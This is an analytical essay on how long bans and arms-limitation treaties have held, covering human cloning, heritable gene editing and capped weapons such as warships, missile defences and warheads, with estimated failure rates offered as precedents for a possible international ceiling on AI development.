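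The laws probably did little to prevent human cloning. Many American states have no ban on cloning a person, and there have been no confirmed cloned births there or in Britain, where it has carried a prison sentence since 2001. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA claims authority over cloning, so an American clinic could still have got into trouble. But if the laws were the main obstacle, one would expect at least a few serious attempts where they were weakest.

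### Rules on heritable editing, before and after CRISPR

The Council of Europe's main convention on biomedicine, opened for signature in April 1997, allows changes to the human genome only if their aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it. In 1997 nobody had a practical way to edit an embryo's genes. Biologists described the tool that made it practical, CRISPR–Cas9, in 2012. A guide RNA leads the protein Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts both strands, and the gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. Guttinger explains that older tools needed a newly engineered protein for each target, so the main advance was that editing became cheap and easy.

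Scientists reacted quickly. In January 2015, 18 people met in Napa, California, and in March and April two groups of scientists asked researchers not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. Laboratory research could continue. That December almost 500 people attended a summit in Washington, organised by the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China. The organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of a particular use. They set no end date and could not enforce their conclusion.

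In the same month, Congress added a rider (an extra clause) to the budget that forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application for a trial using embryos with heritable changes. Since nobody may run such a trial without going through the FDA, the rider works as a ban. It expires with each budget, but Congress has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The ban was still in place at the end of September 2026, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

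### The first edited children

In March 2017, fifteen months after the summit, He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. He used Cas9 on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born from edited embryos.

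The data he presented were poor. Neither girl had the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and the edits appeared to differ between cells of the same embryo. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), there is no proof that the experiment protected them. The family also did not need gene editing to avoid infecting the girls, because clinics can wash sperm to remove the virus. A third child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that had begun before the scandal.

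In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that He and two colleagues had practised medicine illegally and forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Chinese rules had prohibited editing embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. China changed its criminal code in March 2021, and implanting an edited or cloned embryo can now lead to up to seven years in prison.

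He Jiankui broke the scientists' moratorium less than three years after the summit, using a method that specialists considered unsafe. No responsible doctor would have used Cas9 this way, but it worked well enough to produce babies. Many other laboratories had the same skills, and the only other thing they needed was a fertility clinic willing to help.

Three children are far too few to show that embryo editing is safe. If editing seriously harmed one child in ten, there would still be a 73 percent chance that all three were unharmed, and harm might take decades to appear. Krishanu Saha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Scientific American that some people took the births as proof of safety because nobody has reported health problems in the girls.

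### Two requests for a longer halt

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA pause in 1974. They proposed that each government pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it only if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years and judged that its own citizens broadly supported the decision.

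No international agreement of this kind followed, but during the proposed five years the only known birth from an edited embryo was the third child from He's experiment. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said publicly in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent an inherited form of deafness. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed. Rebrikov had the skills and had found interested couples, so his case is better evidence of restraint than the inaction of scientists who never wanted to try.

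On 27 May 2025, three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They also wanted stronger national prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the three, said researchers did not have the tools to make heritable editing safe and would not have them for at least another ten years.

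The organisations acknowledged that heritable editing was already illegal in the United States and much of Europe. A fixed ten-year ban would add protection against the restrictions being lifted early if the science improved. The organisations also had an interest in protecting their own field. Their members develop gene therapies that patients do not pass on, and they warned that premature use in embryos could damage the credibility of all genomic medicine.

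### What the editing studies of 2026 found

Cas9 works poorly in human embryos because an early embryo is bad at repairing DNA when both strands are cut. Egli, now at Columbia University, had shown that such cuts often make the embryo lose part or all of a chromosome. A base editor is gentler because it uses a modified Cas9 that cuts only one strand, attached to an enzyme that converts one DNA letter into another. Researchers, especially in China, had tried base editors in human embryos for years, usually with low efficiency.

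Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two tools on the same genes in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, a preprint from Egli's laboratory posted on 1 June. They chose PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and a pair of fetal haemoglobin genes because researchers already knew these targets well from work in ordinary body cells. They injected fertilised eggs with an editor and sequenced individual cells a few days later.

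- Base editing at PCSK9 changed both copies of the gene in 61 percent of the cells when the researchers injected the editor as a protein, and one copy in another 23 percent.
- After cuts with Cas9, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the targeted stretch of DNA failed, a sign that it was broken or missing. After base editing, every sample gave a copy of normal length.
- The two chromosomes that carried the targets were intact in all 117 base-edited cells that the team checked for chromosome damage.

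The form of the editor also affected how well embryos developed. None of 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making the editor got past the first few cell divisions, while 8 of 25 injected with the finished protein developed normally for several days.

The clearest remaining problem was mosaicism, in which some cells of an embryo carry the edit and others do not. Seven of the nine embryos that could be checked were mosaic. The fertilised egg had already copied its chromosomes when the editor was injected, so the editor had to change four copies of PCSK9 and often missed some. Editing earlier should help. According to Scientific American, the preprint estimates that this would need to happen five to twelve hours after fertilisation.

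In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (25 June 2026), Bower, Orsi and colleagues injected the editor together with the sperm. The Cambridge-led team wanted to switch off NANOG, a gene that early embryos need, to learn what it does. Twelve of 28 embryos reached the blastocyst stage, at about six days, which is close to the usual rate in IVF. The intended edit appeared in 39 of 46 small samples of cells, but 22 of those had it in only one copy or in only some cells. At ten other places in the genome where the researchers thought mistakes were most likely, at most 0.15 percent of the DNA had changed. They found no chromosome loss in the 23 samples they checked.

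Injecting at fertilisation did not reliably produce uniform embryos either. The team was studying development and had no plan to start a pregnancy. A British regulator licensed the work, and the team kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, according to the University of Cambridge.

Egli's results looked less clean when *Nature* published them on 9 September. The preprint's title included the phrase "without chromosomal alterations", but the published title, as given in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), does not. Large deletions occurred, though much less often than with Cas9, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. In some experiments the edit reached every cell, but in others the editor made unpredictable changes, some close to the target.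 The two versions need not conflict much, since finding no damage in 117 cells is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 percent. Egli said it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, and he hopes the study will discourage attempts.

### Companies preparing for a change in the law

Nathan Treff, a co-author of the Columbia study and chief clinical officer of the company Nucleus Genomics, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. He said they brought researchers closer to correcting disease mutations in IVF embryos, Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times. Nucleus will support the next stage of Egli's work, which includes looking for ways to avoid mosaic embryos and trying the editor on embryos of about 100 cells. The federal government doesn't fund such research.

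Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur, launched Origin Genomics in March 2026 after closing an earlier company, Manhattan Genomics. Origin says it only does research, all of it in the United States and under an independent ethics board. Its scientists take stem cells from embryos that patients donated and test which gene editors can correct the cells' mutations. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, is pursuing similar work, and both companies are doing so openly, unlike He.

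There is more demand for heritable gene editing than there ever was for cloning, though it is unclear how much. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. But IVF often yields few embryos. The article describes a couple who went through three rounds of treatment and got eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three were free of a mutation that causes nerve disease. They want three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. If editing worked, they could also use the other five embryos.

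Critics doubt that the companies would stop at preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that their real business is improving babies, which Tie denies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, fears that a company in a hurry will make a mistake and set back the whole field.

Alta Charo, a bioethicist, worries that clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest. Something like this has already happened with mitochondrial replacement, which swaps an egg's faulty mitochondria, small structures with their own DNA, for a donor's. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced a birth after the procedure. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the technique and pointed out that the budget rider prevented it from considering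 an application.

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, and Australia did in 2022. Both countries kept their bans on editing the DNA in the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a person's genes. The bans have narrowed, as the ban on nuclear weapons tests did in 1963. Origin wants to offer the procedure in the United States if federal or state law changes to allow it.

### South Africa takes back a guideline

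In 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines with a section setting out conditions for research on heritable gene editing, which many readers took as permission to proceed. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patients' advocates objected. It says neither the law nor the guidelines ever authorised heritable editing as a treatment.

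At a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, participants discussed whether South Africa should ever allow heritable gene editing and reached no decision. Section 57 of the National Health Act bans reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers editing. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, cited a recent court ruling on choosing a baby's sex and argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choices should cover editing too. The government would then have to justify any restriction. If a court accepted this argument, a ban could end without a vote in parliament.

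Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing. About 70 countries prohibit it, according to Hunt's July 2026 CNN report, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. The public may be less opposed than these laws suggest, since a European survey published that month found more people for embryo editing than against it.

### Did the bans restrain anyone?

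The table shows how long each rule had lasted as of early December 2026, counting the Council of Europe's agreements from the date they opened for signature.

| Rule | Legal life | Life among the parties | Worldwide life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on heritable changes, 1997 | 29 years, continuing | 29 years, continuing, or 22 if a Greek birth in 2019 counts | 21 years (China) |
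| Council of Europe protocol on cloning, 1998 | 28 years, continuing | 28 years, continuing | 28 years, continuing |
| British ban on cloning a baby, 2001 | 25 years, continuing, under a different Act since 2009 | 25 years, continuing | 25 years, continuing |
| Chinese rule on editing embryos for reproduction, 2003 | 23 years, continuing, with criminal penalties since 2021 | 15 years | 15 years |
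| Washington summit statement, 2015 | 11 years, never withdrawn | Nobody formally bound | Under 3 years (China) |
| US budget rider, 2015 | Nearly 11 years, by repeated renewal | Nearly 11 years, continuing | Under 3 years (China) |

The Greek birth followed mitochondrial replacement at an Athens clinic. Lawyers can argue about whether the procedure changes a descendant's genome as the convention means it, so even here the count depends on a definition.

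The two cloning rows have the best records in the table and are the least informative. A ban's clean record is evidence that it worked only if that record would have been less likely without it. Cloning a person was dangerous, unpopular and of little use, so very probably no one would have cloned a child even without the bans. Twenty-eight clean years should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how well bans work. An AI ceiling could build up the same kind of record if governments adopted it several years before anyone could exceed it. Those years without a violation would not show whether the ceiling would hold once someone could exceed it.

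Editing provides better evidence because a few people had both the ability and the motive to do it. He Jiankui went ahead under a rule that carried no criminal penalties. Rebrikov held back after his government objected, Zhang moved the critical step abroad, and Tie is trying to change the law before she does anything it prohibits. Rules clearly affected what the last three did, even though Zhang found a way round them. The period since He went to prison is the most informative. Cas9 can still produce babies as it did in 2018, and almost everyone in the field knows this, but no further birth has come to light in seven years. Fear of punishment is one explanation. Another is that scientists learned in those years how badly Cas9 damages embryos, which would have put off anyone who cared about the result. There may also have been births that went unreported, since a clinic that had succeeded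 illegally would keep quiet.

The rules may also have helped keep the techniques from becoming safe. The Columbia team judged mosaicism from nine embryos, and a field with public money and fewer restrictions would have had more embryos to study. But most of these bans deliberately allowed laboratory research, which produced the better gene editors and will eventually test the bans by making the techniques safe enough to use.

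The condition for lifting the ban is also very hard to meet. The scientists of 2015 wanted to wait until editing was safe, but Guttinger argues that the containment used for recombinant DNA has no equivalent here, because nobody can learn what an edit does to a person without letting the person be born. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, made the same point to Hunt about trials of pregnancy. Animal studies and tests on embryos can reduce the uncertainty, but testing a few cells can't rule out mosaicism in the rest, and testing every cell destroys the embryo. To lift the ban, a government will have to accept a risk to the first children.

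Base editing has not yet tested the bans, because its leading practitioners say it is still unsafe. The test will begin if someone can reliably produce uniformly edited embryos, since doctors could then no longer refuse on grounds of risk alone. If people have held back mainly because the technology was unsafe, births from edited embryos should follow within a few years, probably in a country with weak enforcement. If the laws do restrain people, companies should keep lobbying, and the first legal births should come under a narrow exemption for serious disease, as they did with mitochondrial replacement in Britain.

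## Treaties that set a ceiling: warships, missile defences and nuclear warheads

Treaties that cap the size or number of weapons are a closer match for an AI ceiling than bans on human cloning or biological weapons. Those bans leave no legal version to build, so they offer little evidence of how developers would behave just below a ceiling. Under the weapons treaties, the parties kept their battleships, missile defences and warheads, agreed on how to measure them, and then tried to get as much as they could from what the rules allowed.

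| Treaty | Limit | Signed | In force | Exit terms | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Size, guns and total tonnage of large warships | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 to 31 December 1936 | Two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 200 launchers each, cut to 100 under a 1974 protocol | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 to 13 June 2002 | No end date, six months' notice | The United States withdrew |
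| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 to 2 August 2019 | No end date, six months' notice | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 15-year term, six months' notice | Expired |
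| New START | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 10-year term, one extension of up to five years, three months' notice | Expired |

Of these treaties, the INF Treaty is least like a ceiling because it banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles outright. But the parties could keep missiles with shorter or longer ranges and put intermediate-range missiles on ships and aircraft.

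Finke, who surveyed the other four, gives the length of the naval treaty as a minimum of around 14 years and later as a "24-year period". The longer figure is a mistake. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936, less than 15 years after it was signed, as the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) allowed.

### How navies built up to the limit

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all spending more on new battleships than they wanted to. The Washington treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (the largest gun-armed warships), Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few named exceptions none of the five could start building one for ten years. The United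 States agreed to scrap 15 older battleships and 13 unfinished ones.

The treaty did stop the race to build battleships. In 1930 the parties met in London and agreed not to start replacement battleships before 1937, apart from some that France and Italy already had the right to build (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

Meanwhile, naval designers took advantage of what the treaty did not count. It measured a ship by its standard displacement, which is its weight when ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Britain interpreted this as excluding the water in a ship's anti-torpedo compartments too. It also saved weight by putting all nine main guns of the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* in front of the bridge, which shortened the stretch of hull that needed thick armour. Both ships had standard displacements below 35,000 tons.

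The US Navy stretched the rules further. Each party could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, weighed about 36,000 tons each. The navy relied on a separate clause that let parties add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to the capital ships and carriers they were keeping. It continued to list both ships at 33,000 tons.

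The treaty let each party build as many smaller warships as it liked, provided none weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. France made sure of this when it ratified the treaty, declaring that the ratios for battleships and carriers did not extend to other types. The weight limit became a target, and all five navies were soon building cruisers of close to 10,000 tons. To fit large guns and powerful engines into that weight, designers gave up armour, and the first two French ships were "virtually unprotected", according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

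The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count as one. The London treaty closed that gap but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then built torpedo boats just under that size and gave them far too many weapons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

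Some governments understated the weight of their ships. Each party had to report a new ship's dimensions and displacement, but nobody had the right to check. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, begun in 1929, were more than 1,000 tons over the limit. Italy declared its *Littorio*-class battleships, begun in October 1934, at 35,000 tons each, but they displaced more than 40,000. The British got a close look at one of the cruisers only because the *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar in 1936 after an explosion on board. The dockyard there found that the ship was much too heavy.

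### Why Japan left the naval treaty

The treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted its share and left, not because of this cheating. At the Washington talks, Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60 percent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, agreed to this because he thought Japan would lose an arms race. When the talks began, Japan had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but a GDP only 18 percent as large, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

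Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain, and they grew angrier when the London treaty applied similar ratios to cruisers. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed that treaty through. Relations with the United States worsened after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its full treaty allowance. The navy had previously left much of that allowance unused, so Japan's relative strength had been greater than the treaty ratio. In talks that autumn Japan demanded naval equality, and the United States and Britain refused.

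On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice to end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest possible date. *Time* reported that everyone had long expected this. Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and builders laid its keel in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed. The navy hoped to stay ahead for some years, partly because American battleships had to be narrow enough for the Panama Canal. But in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match.

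The United States, Britain and France tried to keep the limits in place with another London treaty in 1936, which was to last until 1942. It let them raise the limits if other countries would not comply, and in 1938 they raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

### Missile defences: a limit that cost little at first

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one built a good defence against missiles, the other would want more missiles to get through it. Under the ABM Treaty each could place up to 100 launchers at each of two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. They also promised not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). This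 promise makes the treaty one of the better precedents for AI, since the parties gave up weapons that nobody had yet built.

For a long time, however, neither country wanted much more than the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, while the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), shut its only site in 1976. An attacker could overwhelm such a system cheaply by putting several warheads on each missile. As with cloning, compliance is therefore weak evidence that the treaty held either country back.

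The treaty survived one serious breach. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) dates the dispute from 1983 to 1993. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, probably because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working national defence.

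The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when a small defence began to look useful. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American planners thought they could stop a handful of missiles from such a country, even if they could never stop a Russian attack. On 13 December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice, saying the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". Russia called this a mistake but reacted mildly at first. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

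### What the missile and warhead limits left out

On the same day as the ABM Treaty, the two governments signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers for five years. By then, a missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets (Budlong, 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*). The freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands.

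START counted warheads as well as missiles and bombers, and inspectors checked the count. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations, and the treaty still ran for its full 15 years.

New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was also looser than it sounds. According to the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Warheads in storage did not count, and the Russian state agency TASS describes them as a "breakout potential" that a country could deploy fairly quickly. Russia and the United States could therefore each have stockpiles of more than 3,100 warheads without breaking the treaty.

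The parties had seven years to meet the limits, so they were binding for only the last eight of the treaty's 15 years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the limits and inspections operated together for about two years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

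The INF Treaty did more at first. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001, for the full 13 years the treaty specified. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia denied it, saying the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. It also complained about China, which was not a party and had built up a large force of missiles in the forbidden range.

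### How expiry dates and exit clauses shape a treaty's life

The naval treaty, START and New START all ended on dates set in their texts. A fixed-term treaty continues only if the parties agree again, and by then relations between them may be much worse. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START two days before it would have lapsed, but the text allowed only one extension, and five years later they had no replacement. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date and stayed in force until a government decided to leave. Both lasted about twice as long as the fixed-term treaties. Governments may also choose unlimited terms for limits they expect to remain content with, so the drafting may not explain the whole difference.

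A limit can outlast its legal term. When the five-year freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977, both superpowers said they would keep to it while they negotiated the next agreement.

Most arms treaties share the Biological Weapons Convention's "extraordinary events" clause, and the withdrawing party itself decides whether such events have occurred. The real constraint on withdrawal is the notice period. Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*, and roughly seven in ten required more than four months' notice. The ABM and INF treaties required six months, which left little time for a change of mind, and New START's three months left less.

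*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites earlier theory that long notice periods discourage states from leaving to take advantage of others' restraint. The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a delay can help. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement barred withdrawal in its first three years and then required 12 months' notice. The exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election, and the country was out for 107 days (Huikuri, 2023). The three-year bar applied only once, so when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the United States was out a year later.

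A long notice period also gives the departing country time to prepare, as Japan did with the *Yamato*. *Article XV* of a draft AI treaty, published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to address this. It combines an unlimited term and the usual "extraordinary events" clause with 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to help certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. None of the five treaties had a similar requirement. A state that accepted the condition would gain almost nothing by withdrawing, as intended, but a government that badly wanted to leave might stop cooperating. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement preserves too little of its members' sovereignty.

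Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside country could catch up, citing the relative success of the naval treaty. But any party could end that treaty by giving two years' notice from the end of 1934, and a party at war could suspend most of its obligations at once. The treaty did bind its members for the first 14 years in peacetime, which may be the part worth copying. Even without a withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

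*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), an article on what makes arms control endure, describes the same tension between the need for agreements to last and governments' need for room to respond to events.

None of these treaties, nor the others that Finke surveyed, shows how to end a limit once it has done its job. The naval treaty came closest to planning for change. It required a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The ABM Treaty required reviews every five years. Both left the parties to work out at the meeting what had changed and what to do about it. The 1936 London treaty did allow a limit to be raised, but on the condition that rivals had refused to accept it. Supporters of an AI ceiling want to raise it when stronger systems are safe, and they would have to write a test for that without a precedent.

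### How long the ceilings lasted

| Treaty | Legal life, from signing | Time in force | Life among the parties, from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 14 years 11 months | 13 years 4 months | About 7 years (Italian cruisers), or 12 years 8 months if only battleships count |
| ABM Treaty | 30 years | 29 years 8 months | About 7 years, if work on the Krasnoyarsk radar began around 1979 |
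| INF Treaty | 31 years 8 months | 31 years 2 months | About 20 years, if the American charge is right |
| START | 18 years 4 months | 15 years | 18 years 4 months, with no major breach known |
| New START | 15 years 10 months | 15 years | 12 years 10 months, until Russia's suspension |

The treaties' legal lives run from just under 15 years to nearly 32, with a median of 18 years and 4 months. The median is 15 years if counted from entry into force, and about 13 if counted until the first serious breach. All of these are well above the five years Finke proposes for an AI agreement.

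Worldwide life adds little here, except for the INF Treaty. No outside country had anywhere near 1,550 nuclear warheads, and none exceeded the naval limits before the parties did. But China already had missiles in the INF range when that treaty was signed, so the treaty's worldwide life was zero.

When a treaty stays in force for a long time, that can also be a sign that nobody is checking compliance. In Budlong's comparison of arms control agreements, those without verification tended to last longer. Budlong measured only how long states stayed in an agreement, and a state can stay in while violating it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

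These five treaties are not a random sample, because all of them are famous and all have ended. Koremenos's research uses a random sample of all the agreements submitted to the United Nations, but most of those have nothing to do with limiting weapons. Four less famous ceilings each ended within nine years. The 1972 freeze on launchers lasted just over five years, the 1930 London treaty under seven, and a 2002 limit on deployed warheads nearly nine, until New START replaced it. The 1936 London treaty lasted about three and a half years before war ended it. The median of all nine is just under 15 years. Leaving out ceilings that are still in force, such as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, makes ceilings look shorter-lived than they are.

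## From seven cases to a yearly rate of failure

A simple average duration works for the nine ceilings that have ended. Most of the earlier bans still stand, so for those we use a hazard rate, or yearly rate of failure, which also counts the years that ongoing bans have lasted so far.

The table lists one rule from each of the seven earlier cases, with its legal life and its worldwide life up to early December 2026. If a ban's legal life ended before anyone broke the ban, its worldwide life ends on the same date.

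| Case | Counted from | Legal life in years | Worldwide life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 3 November 1958 | 2.8, ended | 1.3, ended by France |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 63.3, continuing | 1.2, ended by China |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 54.7, continuing | 0, Soviet Union already in breach |
| Recombinant DNA pause | 26 July 1974 | 0.6, ended | 0.6, ended by agreement |
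| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 10 September 1996 | 30.2, continuing | 1.7, ended by India |
| Cloning (Council of Europe protocol) | January 1998 | 28.9, continuing | 28.9, continuing |
| Heritable editing (Washington summit statement) | December 2015 | 11.0, continuing | 3.0, ended by He Jiankui |
| Total | | 2 endings in 191.5 years | 6 endings in 36.7 years |

Several rules on heritable editing could have served as the case. The Council of Europe's convention dates from 1997, before CRISPR, but the summit statement came after CRISPR, so some people were able to disregard it from the day it was issued.

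### Dividing endings by years

Suppose a ban has the same chance of ending at every moment, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still stands after t years is e^(−λt). A ban that ended after t years contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, which is how probable the whole record would be if λ were the true rate. A ban still standing after t years contributes e^(−λt), because its end date is unknown. Multiplying these terms for all the bans gives λ^d × e^(−λT), where d is the number of endings and T is the total number of years observed. This product is largest when λ = d/T, so d/T is the best estimate of the rate.

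The half-life h is the time it takes for a ban's chance of survival to fall to one half. Setting e^(−λh) equal to 1/2 gives h = ln 2/λ, or about 0.693 divided by the rate.

- Legal count: 2 endings in 191.5 years is a rate of 1.0 percent a year, and a half-life of 66 years.
- Worldwide count: 6 endings in 36.7 years is a rate of 16 percent a year, and a half-life of 4.2 years.

(A rate of 16 percent means a 15 percent chance of failing within any one year, because the ban may already have failed earlier in that year. At 1 percent the difference disappears.)

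The same seven cases therefore imply that a ban has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years by the legal count, but a 19 percent chance by the worldwide count. Both estimates rest on very few endings. If the failure rate is constant and the cases are independent, the 95 percent range is about 0.1 to 3.8 percent a year for the legal rate and 6 to 36 percent for the worldwide rate. These ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates.

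Counting the time until a party broke the rule gives a result in between. Without the summit statement, which formally bound nobody, three bans ended in 126 years: the DNA pause, the 1958 moratorium and the Biological Weapons Convention. That is a failure rate of 2.4 percent a year, or a half-life of 29 years. If the American charge that China carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 is right, the rate rises to 3.3 percent and the half-life falls to 21 years.

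### Choices that move the rate

| Choice | Legal count | Worldwide count |
|---|---|---|
| All seven cases as above | 1.0% a year, half-life 66 years | 16% a year, half-life 4.2 years |
| DNA pause treated as completed instead of failed | 0.5%, 133 years | 14%, 5.1 years |
| Editing counted from the 1997 convention | 1.0%, 73 years | 11%, 6.4 years |
| Cloning left out | 1.2%, 56 years | 77%, 0.9 years |
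| Only one of the two test ban treaties (1963) counted | 1.2%, 56 years | 14%, 4.9 years |
| Soviet weapons programme never exposed | 1.0%, 66 years | 5.5%, 13 years |

The legal rate stays close to 1 percent whatever the choice, because it is based on two endings in nearly two centuries of observation. The worldwide rate ranges from 5.5 to 77 percent.

Most of that instability comes from cloning, which supplies 28.9 of the 36.7 years in the worldwide total. Those years are weak evidence of restraint, because nobody could yet clone a person safely. Without them, the record is six failed bans in fewer than eight years of observation. Dating the editing rule from 1997 similarly adds almost 19 years, 15 of them before CRISPR existed. A low failure rate can therefore result simply from including bans on things that nobody could yet do.

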